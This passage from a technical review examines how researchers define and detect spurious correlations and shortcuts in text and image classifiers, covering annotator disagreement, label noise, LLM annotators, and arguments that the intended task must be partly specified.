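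Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows that two groups of annotators can each be consistent without agreeing with each other. The paper uses 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence. Reliability estimates how consistent a panel's average rating would be if one repeated the exercise with similar people. For coherence, it was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, which are both good scores, but the correlation between the two panels' ratings was only 0.04.

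By the usual formula, the average rating from 20 crowdworkers would have a reliability of about 0.95. It would still be almost useless for predicting the experts' ratings, because the correlation between the two would be only about 0.05 even with all random variation removed. The crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article a summary came from, so they weren't random, but they differed little between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Narayanan doesn't identify why the two groups disagreed. The experts may have known more or understood the task differently, and they also saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.

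Sometimes annotators are careful and well informed but disagree about what should count as evidence. Word labels contain several examples:

- **"Definitely".** Wang and Culotta's annotators had marked this as genuine in Kindle reviews, although Wang, Shu and Culotta later called it spurious.
- **"Idiot" and "stupid".** These were genuine evidence of toxicity to Wang and Culotta's annotators. Ravuru and Srivastava list them among the spurious features of toxic comments.
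- **"Parasites".** Wang and Culotta's annotators marked this as genuine evidence of toxicity, but the people who judged words for the neighbourhood-analysis study called "monkeys" and "animals" spurious.

A majority vote on such words shows which view is more common among the annotators, but not which view fits the task. Their answers may also depend on how the question is worded. Workers marked the dog's limbs as spurious under Singla and Feizi's first definition, for example. Clearer instructions can help. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found annotator agreement too low for training classifiers. It recommends that guidelines specify whether to mark opinions that a text only implies.

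The labels on the texts can also hide disagreement. Up to ten people rated each comment in Wang and Culotta's Wikipedia data. The researchers labeled a comment's sentences toxic if at least 70% of the raters had called the comment toxic, and non-toxic if no more than 50% had. They left out comments that more than 50% but less than 70% of raters had called toxic, and labeled sentences non-toxic even when half the raters had called the comment toxic.

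### When the same labels train and test a method

Several studies use the same labels to guide a method and to judge whether it has succeeded. Wang and Culotta use their word labels to train and score the word classifier, to supply the oracle, and to help define the minority group.

Suppose the annotators had wrongly marked "wonderful" as spurious. The minority group would then include negative sentences such as "A wonderful cast in a dull film". With the invented coefficients used earlier (1.5 for "wonderful", −0.6 for "dull" and −0.1 for "film"), this sentence scores 0.8, so the classifier wrongly labels it positive. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the score to −0.7 and corrects the prediction. This would count as an improvement on the test, even though the classifier has lost a word that genuinely indicates sentiment. Accuracy on the majority group would fall, but deleting a real shortcut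 also lowers it, so the drop would not reveal the annotators' mistake.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues used the words that workers had confirmed as shortcuts to measure their method's precision, decide what to mask, and select test reviews. One test set contained kitchen reviews with a confirmed shortcut, and another contained only those that the original classifier had misclassified. The original classifier therefore scores 0 on the second set, and any changed prediction counts as an improvement. On the larger set, accuracy was 99.15% both before and after retraining with the shortcuts masked, so the retrained classifier must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

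The image studies have a similar problem. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues used the same labels both to choose the images for retraining and to measure the accuracy gap that retraining was meant to close. If workers had mislabelled a genuine feature as spurious, closing the gap would still have looked like success.

Testing on independent examples or labels avoids evaluating a correction by the same features it targets. In their NLI experiments, Ravuru and Srivastava gave little weight to worst-group accuracy because its groups depended on negation, one of the features they were trying to correct for. They relied more on HANS, whose examples other researchers had written. For toxicity, they formed their training groups from automatically discovered features but tested the classifier on identity groups that people had labelled separately.

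### How much label errors cost in training

Several experiments have measured the effect of label errors, mostly in group labels. In a dataset of birds, for example, a group label might record the type of bird and whether the background is land or water. Methods that use these labels typically balance the groups, so that birds on the less common background for their type count as much in training as the others.

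*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) analyses random errors in the background label. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, worst-group accuracy after balancing falls steadily as the error rate rises, until at 50% balancing is no better than ordinary training.

Most of the damage comes early. Suppose there are four groups, and each of the two minority groups makes up a share π = 2% of the data, as in one of their examples. If a share *p* of the background labels is wrong, the share of examples labelled as a given minority group is:

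π′ = (1 − p)π + p(0.5 − π)

The first term counts real minority examples, and the second counts majority examples with the wrong background label. The table applies this formula and a related one from the paper.

| Background labels that are wrong | Real minority examples among those labelled minority | Actual share of each minority group after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 5% | 44% | 11% |
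| 10% | 27% | 7% |
| 20% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |

Even when annotators label 95% of examples correctly, more than half of the examples they label as minority come from the majority, because there are 24 times as many majority examples to mislabel. These errors undo more than half of the balancing.

Stromberg and colleagues suggest training without group labels. They first train a deliberately simple model that relies on the shortcut, then treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority. On several public datasets, this did better than the leading methods that use group labels, even when only 5% of the labels were wrong. But they still assume that a small, correctly labelled set is available for choosing the method's settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges a similar dependence. Some of the methods it compares use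 no group labels in training, but the researchers chose the final version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to measure.

Errors elsewhere in the data seem to matter less if the small set with group labels is clean. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tested a method that uses such a set to decide how much weight each remaining example should get. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the class labels in the remaining data. The method gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples almost no weight. The researchers recommend spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the set with group labels.

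Labelling errors in real data may not be spread evenly across groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harsher test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in the minority groups and none in the others. At 60%, with two classes, most of the examples that should contradict the shortcut would appear to support it. The paper also notes that Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, already contains mislabelled pictures.

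None of these experiments corrupted the labels on words or neurons, so they are only indirect evidence about methods like Wang and Culotta's. In the antonym-swap experiments described earlier, most of the benefit came from about the first 100 genuine words, so a team with a list of that size might gain more by checking it than by adding to it.

### Can language models replace the annotators?

Ravuru and Srivastava checked their judge, Qwen3-32B, against a collection of NLI examples that each had 100 human answers. The collection is deliberately weighted towards examples people disagree about. For each of 1,350 examples, the judge accepted or rejected each of the three possible labels separately. Its decisions matched the human majority 80.3% of the time.

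That figure also needs correcting for chance. Two of the three labels are always wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 66.7%, the same as Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the six models tested. Qwen3-32B accepted 72.7% of the correct labels and rejected 84.1% of the wrong ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.56. The best model, Gemini Flash, had only slightly higher accuracy, at 81.6%.

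The judge seemed to do better on actual edits, as 94 of the 100 edits in the manual audit kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were borderline NLI cases that a more lenient reviewer would have accepted, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely". With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 88% and 97%. Only one person did the audit, so it is unknown whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

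Both checks tested whether a text had the right label, but not whether people would agree with GPT-4o that a feature was unnecessary for the task. Of GPT-4o's judgements, this is the one that most directly replaces those of Wang and Culotta's annotators.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compared a larger Qwen model with three psychologists in judging whether each of 723 candidate features inside a language model was valid. After discussing their disagreements, the psychologists accepted 138 features. The model accepted 286, including 103 (about three-quarters) of the psychologists' 138, but the psychologists had rejected almost two-thirds of its choices. Overall agreement was 70%, with a kappa of only about 0.31. The researchers kept the model as a first filter and had a psychologist check its labels.

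Language models do better on some other tasks. In *Auto-Features*, the kappa between a model and a person was 0.68, slightly above the 0.64 between two people. But *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that models did worse than human experts on five datasets from three specialised fields. Asking the same model several times made little difference, which would make sense if the errors came from missing knowledge. Newer models may have closed some of the gap.

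More consistent labels can be a drawback when people disagree about the task itself. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so using them to label hate speech could hide real differences of opinion. Majority voting can also hide disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), taking a majority vote among either models or people raised agreement between models and people by 0.07 to 0.08 on a chance-corrected scale, but the paper adds that a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

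A model can still help estimate what a particular group thinks. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that models can predict a group's average opinion better than individual annotators can, even annotators who belong to the group. One person's answer is a noisy estimate of the group's average. A developer could use a model's estimates to find out whether two groups would label "idiot" differently, but would still have to decide whose view the classifier should follow.

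That choice also affects whether a model seems good enough to replace people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test that leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person is closer to the rest. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. This is stricter than reporting a single agreement figure, but the result still depends on who is on the panel. In Narayanan's data, one language model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Narayanan tried models of six sizes, the largest 64 times as large as the smallest, and none had an average correlation above 0.06 with the crowdworkers.

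## Can a shortcut be defined without naming the intended task?

People can't judge whether a word should count as evidence without some idea of what the classifier is for. Annotators who disagree about "idiot" may have different tasks in mind. A definition of "spurious" that left out the task would settle such disputes and might let a program separate spurious features from genuine ones using the data alone.

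In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and recorded the reason or reasons each paper gave for treating a correlation as undesirable.

| Why a model should not use the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on unseen data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
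| It causes social or ethical harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person doing the same task would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

In statistics, "spurious" normally means "not causal", but few of these papers used that definition. Many defined the term loosely, so the counts depend partly on how Bell and Wang interpreted those papers.

Defining a shortcut by relevance still requires naming the task, because a feature can only be relevant to a particular task. Bell and Wang illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench, a freshwater fish. ImageNet's classes include "tench" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. With a different list of classes, the angler could be the relevant part.

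Even a fixed list of classes may not determine which features are spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* discusses a classifier that sorts birds into land birds and water birds. The background is spurious if the developer wants the classifier to judge the bird's body, but relevant if the developer wants it to judge the habitat, in which case the body is spurious.

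Other definitions depend on the task less explicitly. Joshi and colleagues' measure (one minus sufficiency) and Ravuru and Srivastava's label-preserving edits require someone to know the correct label of an altered text. Under Singla and Feizi's rule, genuine features are parts of the object, so someone has to say what the object is.

Bell and Wang conclude that calling a correlation spurious usually reflects what a developer or user intends, not a property of the data. Their survey supports this as a description of how researchers use the word, but it can't show that a better definition is impossible.

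### No causal link to the label

A feature can be genuine without causing the label. Fever is an effect of influenza, not a cause, but a program that diagnoses influenza should still take it into account. Text can have the same structure. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) treats a film review's star rating as a cause of its words. If only causes of the label counted as genuine, the word "wonderful" would then be a spurious feature for predicting the rating.

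Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that one can also describe the words as causing the label, because an annotator reads the words before choosing it. Whether "wonderful" is genuine would then depend on whether the label came from the reviewer or from an annotator, although the word is equally good evidence in both cases.

Broadening the definition to accept effects as well as causes would still exclude some useful features that are neither. In an example from Bell and Wang, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The tides and the brightness don't affect each other, but a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

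The broader definition also accepts features that a classifier should ignore. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) discusses chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of the images show a thin tube that doctors inserted to treat the condition. The tube is an effect of the disease, but a classifier meant for untreated patients shouldn't rely on it. If a hospital wanted to search its archive for everyone who had ever had a collapsed lung, the tube would be good evidence. The images, labels and causal links would be the same for both purposes.

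### Failure on new data

In Bell and Wang's survey, the most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it doesn't hold on new data. Researchers rarely specify which data they mean. Every correlation fails on some possible dataset. For example, one could collect reviews in which "wonderful" is always sarcastic. Limiting the definition to "natural" changes doesn't settle which data count, because a correlation may hold in another city but not on another continent.

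A correlation can also be temporary and still worth using. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of asking who is president of the United States. When they wrote, the sensible answer was Joe Biden, although that would have been wrong in 2019. Other correlations last but are still unwanted. For example, the names of frequently harassed groups correlate with toxicity, and this may hold on a new website too.

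Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition that makes the choice of data explicit. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part that meet two conditions:

- **In training,** the spurious part carries information about the correct answer that the core part lacks.
- **In deployment,** once one knows the core part, the spurious part carries no further information about the correct answer.

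A shortcut is then a model's reliance on the spurious part. The definition is precise, but someone has to specify the deployment distribution, which includes the correct answers as well as the inputs. For the bird classifier, someone has to decide whether a duck on dry land counts as a water bird, and that decision already specifies the intended task for the disputed cases.

Tanaka and colleagues had an unusually clear way to make this decision. Their models predict how well different optimisation algorithms will do on a numerical problem. Some of these algorithms only check which of two candidate solutions has the better value, so stretching the scale of values without changing their order doesn't affect their performance, and the correct prediction stays the same.

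The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. After stretching, one model's R² fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 both before and after. The drop is strong evidence of a shortcut because the researchers could prove that the correct answers had not changed. For algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching can change the correct answers too, so a similar drop would be harder to interpret.

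### Any correlation with a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a definition that a program can apply by counting. They argue that in language understanding, no single word should reveal anything about the label, because context can always change its meaning. With two labels, this requires

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ

Any word that departs from 0.5 has a spurious correlation with the label, including "amazing" in film reviews.

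To show how such correlations arise, they imagine a person who collects balanced examples but discards a negative one containing "amazing" with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples with that word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If *r* is 0.5, the share is 67%. Whether this departure is statistically detectable depends on the number of examples *n*:

z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

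With 9 examples, *z* is 1, which could easily be chance, but with 900 it is 10. As a dataset grows, even slight habits among the people who write it therefore become detectable, and the list of spurious words gets longer.

Eisenstein tests the definition on an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. If 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, "pizza" predicts a positive label. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment, so the correlation is spurious in the usual sense.

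Suppose half of the positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't delicious". "Delicious" now appears equally often with both labels, so it passes Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. In more realistic data, where people rarely write "isn't disappointing", "delicious" would fail the test just as "pizza" does. So the counts alone don't show whether a word affects the label or merely occurs with it.

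Schwartz and Stanovsky show that if single words are spurious because context can change their meaning, pairs of words are too. In their toy training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misclassify "not very good".

Balancing the word pairs too would require adding "very good" with a negative label and each of the other three pairs with its opposite label. Every text would then appear with both labels, so a classifier would have nothing to learn. Balancing only single words avoids this, but Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

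They also acknowledge that whether "amazing" counts as a shortcut depends on the goal. Using the word helps a system that only has to classify film reviews accurately, but it is a distraction in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their definition therefore assumes that the goal is to test this understanding.

### Easier to learn than the right feature

Ease of learning isn't enough to define a shortcut. Many shortcuts are simple, and networks often learn simple features first, but genuine features, such as words of praise in sentiment classification, are also easy to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) therefore describes shortcuts as both easy to learn and misleading.

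Their formal definition compares pairs of inputs. Take pictures of red and green digits, and a classifier that gives one label to red digits and another to green ones, whatever their shape. For pairs that differ in colour but share a shape, one calculates

S_colour = (share of pairs to which the classifier gives the same label) − (share of pairs whose correct labels are the same)

S_shape is the same calculation for pairs that differ in shape but share a colour. Colour is a shortcut relative to shape if S_colour is smaller than S_shape, and the size of the bias is half the difference.

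| What the correct label follows | S_colour | S_shape | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The pictures and the classifier are the same in both rows. Only the correct labels differ, and Li and colleagues take these from a "ground truth" function that they assume is known. Their formula doesn't include ease of learning, which they consider later when they analyse how training proceeds.

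They also assume that the task has a core feature, which two inputs share exactly when they have the same correct label. The word "wonderful" would not meet this demanding standard, because many positive reviews don't contain it. They prove that if a core feature exists, any classifier with some right and some wrong predictions has a shortcut. But the classifier's own predictions can usually serve as the shortcut's "feature", so even random mistakes would count as shortcuts, which makes the result less alarming.

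### Features that people would not use, or that cause harm

Researchers often call a feature spurious if a person wouldn't use it. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, criticise image classifiers that recognise objects by texture, because people rely mainly on shape. But developers of medical systems often hope to outperform doctors, perhaps by using real signs of disease that doctors miss. People also use context, and someone who sees a blurry animal in a desert may well guess it is a camel.

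It is also unclear which people should set the standard. Bell and Wang note that some findings about visual perception differ between societies, and that most psychology experiments have used participants from rich Western countries. Whichever people are chosen, the standard is what they would use to do the same task, so the definition already includes the task.

Harm is also a poor definition, because a spurious correlation can do little harm and a real one can be harmful. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and hair-colour classifiers tend to rely on gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious, although relying on it probably does little harm. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that nearly always depicts nurses as women reflects a real pattern but also reinforces a stereotype. Whether it should do so depends on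 whether its developers want it to depict the world as it is or as it could be.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

Each of these definitions has its own weaknesses, so a cleverer one might still succeed. The symmetry argument is an attempt to rule this out for any definition that uses only the training data. It has four premises:

1. In some training set of coloured digits, colour and shape predict the label equally well.
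2. There are two worlds in which this could have happened. In the "shape world", shape is the genuine feature and colour merely accompanied it. In the "colour world", the roles are reversed.
3. Both worlds produce the same pictures and labels, with the same probabilities.
4. A procedure that uses only the pictures and labels gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data.

The procedure must therefore name the same feature as genuine in both worlds, and it will be wrong in one of them. If it instead chooses at random, picking shape with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* in the shape world and 1 − *p* in the colour world, so it can't do better than 50% in both. More data wouldn't help, because the extra examples would also be the same in both worlds.

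The third premise needs the most support, because the two worlds could plausibly leave different traces. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which they leave the same traces. The first premise is stronger than necessary, since colour and shape don't have to be equally predictive.

| Features that agree with the label | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Both colour and shape | 63.75% |
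| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

In the shape world, the label follows shape 75% of the time. Colour then agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. Both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pictures.

In the colour world, the label follows colour 85% of the time. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, which averages to 75%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.75 gives the same 63.75%, and the other three rows also match.

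Lin and colleagues then prove a general version. They assume that:

- the genuine features are the direct causes of the label, which also depends on independent random noise
- the input contains enough information to recover both the genuine and the spurious features
- the data come from several environments, such as different places or periods, but nothing records which example came from which.

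The proof swaps the roles of the features. Let *v* be the genuine feature, *s* the spurious one and *y* the label. One can imagine a process that first produces *s*, then chooses *y* based on *s*, and finally chooses *v* based on both. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(s) · P(y | s) · P(v | s, y) = P(v, s, y)

The new process therefore generates exactly the same data, but *s* is now the cause of the label. (If there are several genuine features, it is enough to swap one of them.)

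The swapped process is sometimes absurd, since standing in a desert doesn't turn a cow into a camel. But ruling it out takes knowledge that isn't in the photographs or labels, which supports the argument's conclusion. The theorem also equates genuine features with direct causes, which is too narrow because it excludes symptoms. The four-premise argument doesn't depend on this definition, because it works for any meaning of "genuine" that can differ between two worlds with the same data.

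Lin and colleagues also tested the problem on real classifiers, using one dataset of coloured digits for each world. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on test pictures in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is genuine | Colour is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
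| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the genuine feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL trains an ordinary model, assumes that the model has relied on the spurious feature, and uses the model's errors to divide the data into environments. This works when colour is spurious, because the ordinary model relies on colour. When colour is genuine, the same assumption leads EIIL to discard it. Invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky and colleagues) did well on both datasets, but it was given the true environments.

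### Adding environments

Knowing which environment each example came from lets us tell the genuine feature from the shortcut, because the genuine feature's link with the label stays the same across environments. In the shape world, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both halves of the data, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other.

However, one could also divide the same pooled pictures so that colour's link to the label stayed constant and shape's changed. The division therefore determines which feature looks genuine. A developer who chooses environments in effect defines the intended rule as the one that stays the same across them.

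Lin and colleagues propose a method, also called ZIN, that finds a useful division using side information such as the time or place of each example. They show that it needs two conditions. If H stands for the uncertainty that remains about the label, these are:

H(label | genuine features, environment) = H(label | genuine features)

H(label | spurious feature, environment) < H(label | spurious feature)

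The equation means that, given the genuine features, knowing the environment adds no information. The inequality must hold for every spurious feature under at least one possible division. If cows stand on grass in every country in the dataset, dividing by country won't reveal that grass is spurious.

In an experiment with satellite data, classifiers were trained to identify types of land cover outside Africa and tested on data from Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the side information but only 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues say climate worked less well because it is itself evidence about land cover, which violates the equation. Choosing suitable side information therefore requires some knowledge of how the label comes about.

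### Stating what should not matter

A developer can instead name something that should make no difference. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier *f* counterfactually invariant to a property *Z* if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here *X(z)* is the text as it would have been if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" shouldn't change the predicted sentiment.

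Stating that a feature is irrelevant specifies only part of the task. This can be an advantage, because a developer can state that cuisine is irrelevant to sentiment without being able to define sentiment. But the statement doesn't identify any other shortcuts, and a classifier that labels every text positive would satisfy it, so the labels still have to specify the rest of the task.

Training a classifier to be invariant requires more knowledge, because nobody observes the same review with every possible value of *Z*. Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant classifier's predictions should show in ordinary data, but which pattern applies depends on the causal structure. Suppose *Z* is a film's genre. If the reviewer's rating influences the text, predictions should be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same rating. If the text influences the label and a hidden common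 cause links the label to genre, predictions should be unrelated to genre overall. The two requirements generally conflict, and choosing the wrong one can remove useful information or fail to make the classifier invariant.

Veitch and colleagues also define an association as "purely spurious" if, roughly, once *Z* is known, the part of the text that *Z* doesn't affect contains everything the text can reveal about the label. Someone still has to choose *Z*, so the definition doesn't rest on data and causation alone. They write that it is up to each analyst to judge whether a given dependence is spurious, and that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable in some applications.

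### Preferring some kinds of rule

A learning method can also have a built-in preference, for example for shape over colour. For text, Eisenstein suggests a preference for features that are directly informative about only a few labels across many tasks. "Delicious" carries information about sentiment but little about most other questions, while "not" can affect the answer to almost any question. This preference might justify treating the two words differently, but neither word counts nor counterfactual invariance can justify that in Eisenstein's grammar.

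A preference comes closest to avoiding the problem because it needs no information about the particular task. It is a guess about the kinds of task people usually set, and it may often be right, since developers probably want a classifier to identify an object's shape more often than its colour. But the results for EIIL show what happens when the guess is wrong, and developers cannot detect the mistake from the training data.

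### Describing the task or labelling a few more examples

The most direct solution is to tell the system what to do, such as "label the digit's shape and ignore its colour". Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend moving from large training sets towards models that need few or no examples. A model that follows instructions could be given the missing information in words. However, this solution names the intended task. A vague description can also leave the problem unsolved. For example, "Sort these into land birds and water birds" doesn't specify whether to judge the bird or its habitat.

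Lee and colleagues show that a few well-chosen labels can do the same job. Their method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. **Find different rules.** A network learns two rules that both fit the training labels. It also receives unlabelled pictures in which the spurious correlation is weaker, and training makes the two sets of predictions on these pictures as statistically independent as possible. Simply making them disagree wouldn't work, because a rule and its exact opposite use the same feature.
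2. **Choose between them.** A person labels the pictures on which the rules disagree most, and the method keeps the more accurate rule.

For the photographs of cows and camels, the two rules might be "animal" and "background", and one labeled photograph of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between them.

To test the method, the researchers removed every training example that contradicted the spurious correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy. DivDis used 16 extra labels.

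| Label to predict | Spurious feature | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 50.0% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| NLI label | Negation | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Ordinary training had neither the unlabelled pictures nor the extra labels, so this isn't an equal comparison. In a fairer one, on birds and faces, DivDis with 4 extra labels did better than two other methods with 128. The advantage was much smaller on the X-rays of collapsed lungs, where DivDis raised the AUC on images without the tube from 0.717 to 0.737.

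The extra labels only help to choose among the rules the network has found. In one test, each input combined four small pictures, and any of the four could predict the label. With four rules to learn, DivDis easily found the one for handwritten digits. For the hardest type of picture, its best rule was right only 53.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a model trained directly on that type and 50% for guessing. If that picture had been the intended feature, labelling more examples would have helped little.

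DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures in which the features don't always occur together. If every cow in them stood on grass, the animal and background rules would always give the same answer. The choice of pictures therefore determines which rules the person can choose between, though it doesn't specify which one is right.

### How much of the task has to be named

None of these additions identifies the genuine feature in every case without information about the intended task. Instructions and extra labels provide that information directly, while environments and stated invariances provide it through someone's choice of what should stay the same. A preference for certain rules relies instead on an assumption about typical tasks.

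But nobody has to describe the task completely. One label distinguishes the two rules in the cow example, and one stated invariance is enough to rule out reliance on directors' names. A program can also measure what a classifier relies on, or find several rules that fit the same data, before anyone decides which rule is right.

Wang and Culotta's word labels are another partial description of the task. Their program can calculate a word's treatment effect and the similarity of its matches without any information about the intended task. The symmetry argument implies that those measurements, however accurate, can't always determine whether the word is spurious. The annotators' answers give the word classifier examples of what should count as evidence.
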